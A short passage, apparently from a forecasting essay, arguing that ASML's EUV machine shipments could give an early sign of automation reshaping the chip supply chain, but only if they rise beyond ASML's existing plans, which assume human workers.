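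EUV shipments may give the earliest clear sign that automation has changed these relations, because ASML reports shipments regularly and its suppliers face many of the same limits as the rest of the supply chain. But only a rise beyond ASML's existing plans would be evidence of such a change, because the company expects to carry out those plans with human workers.
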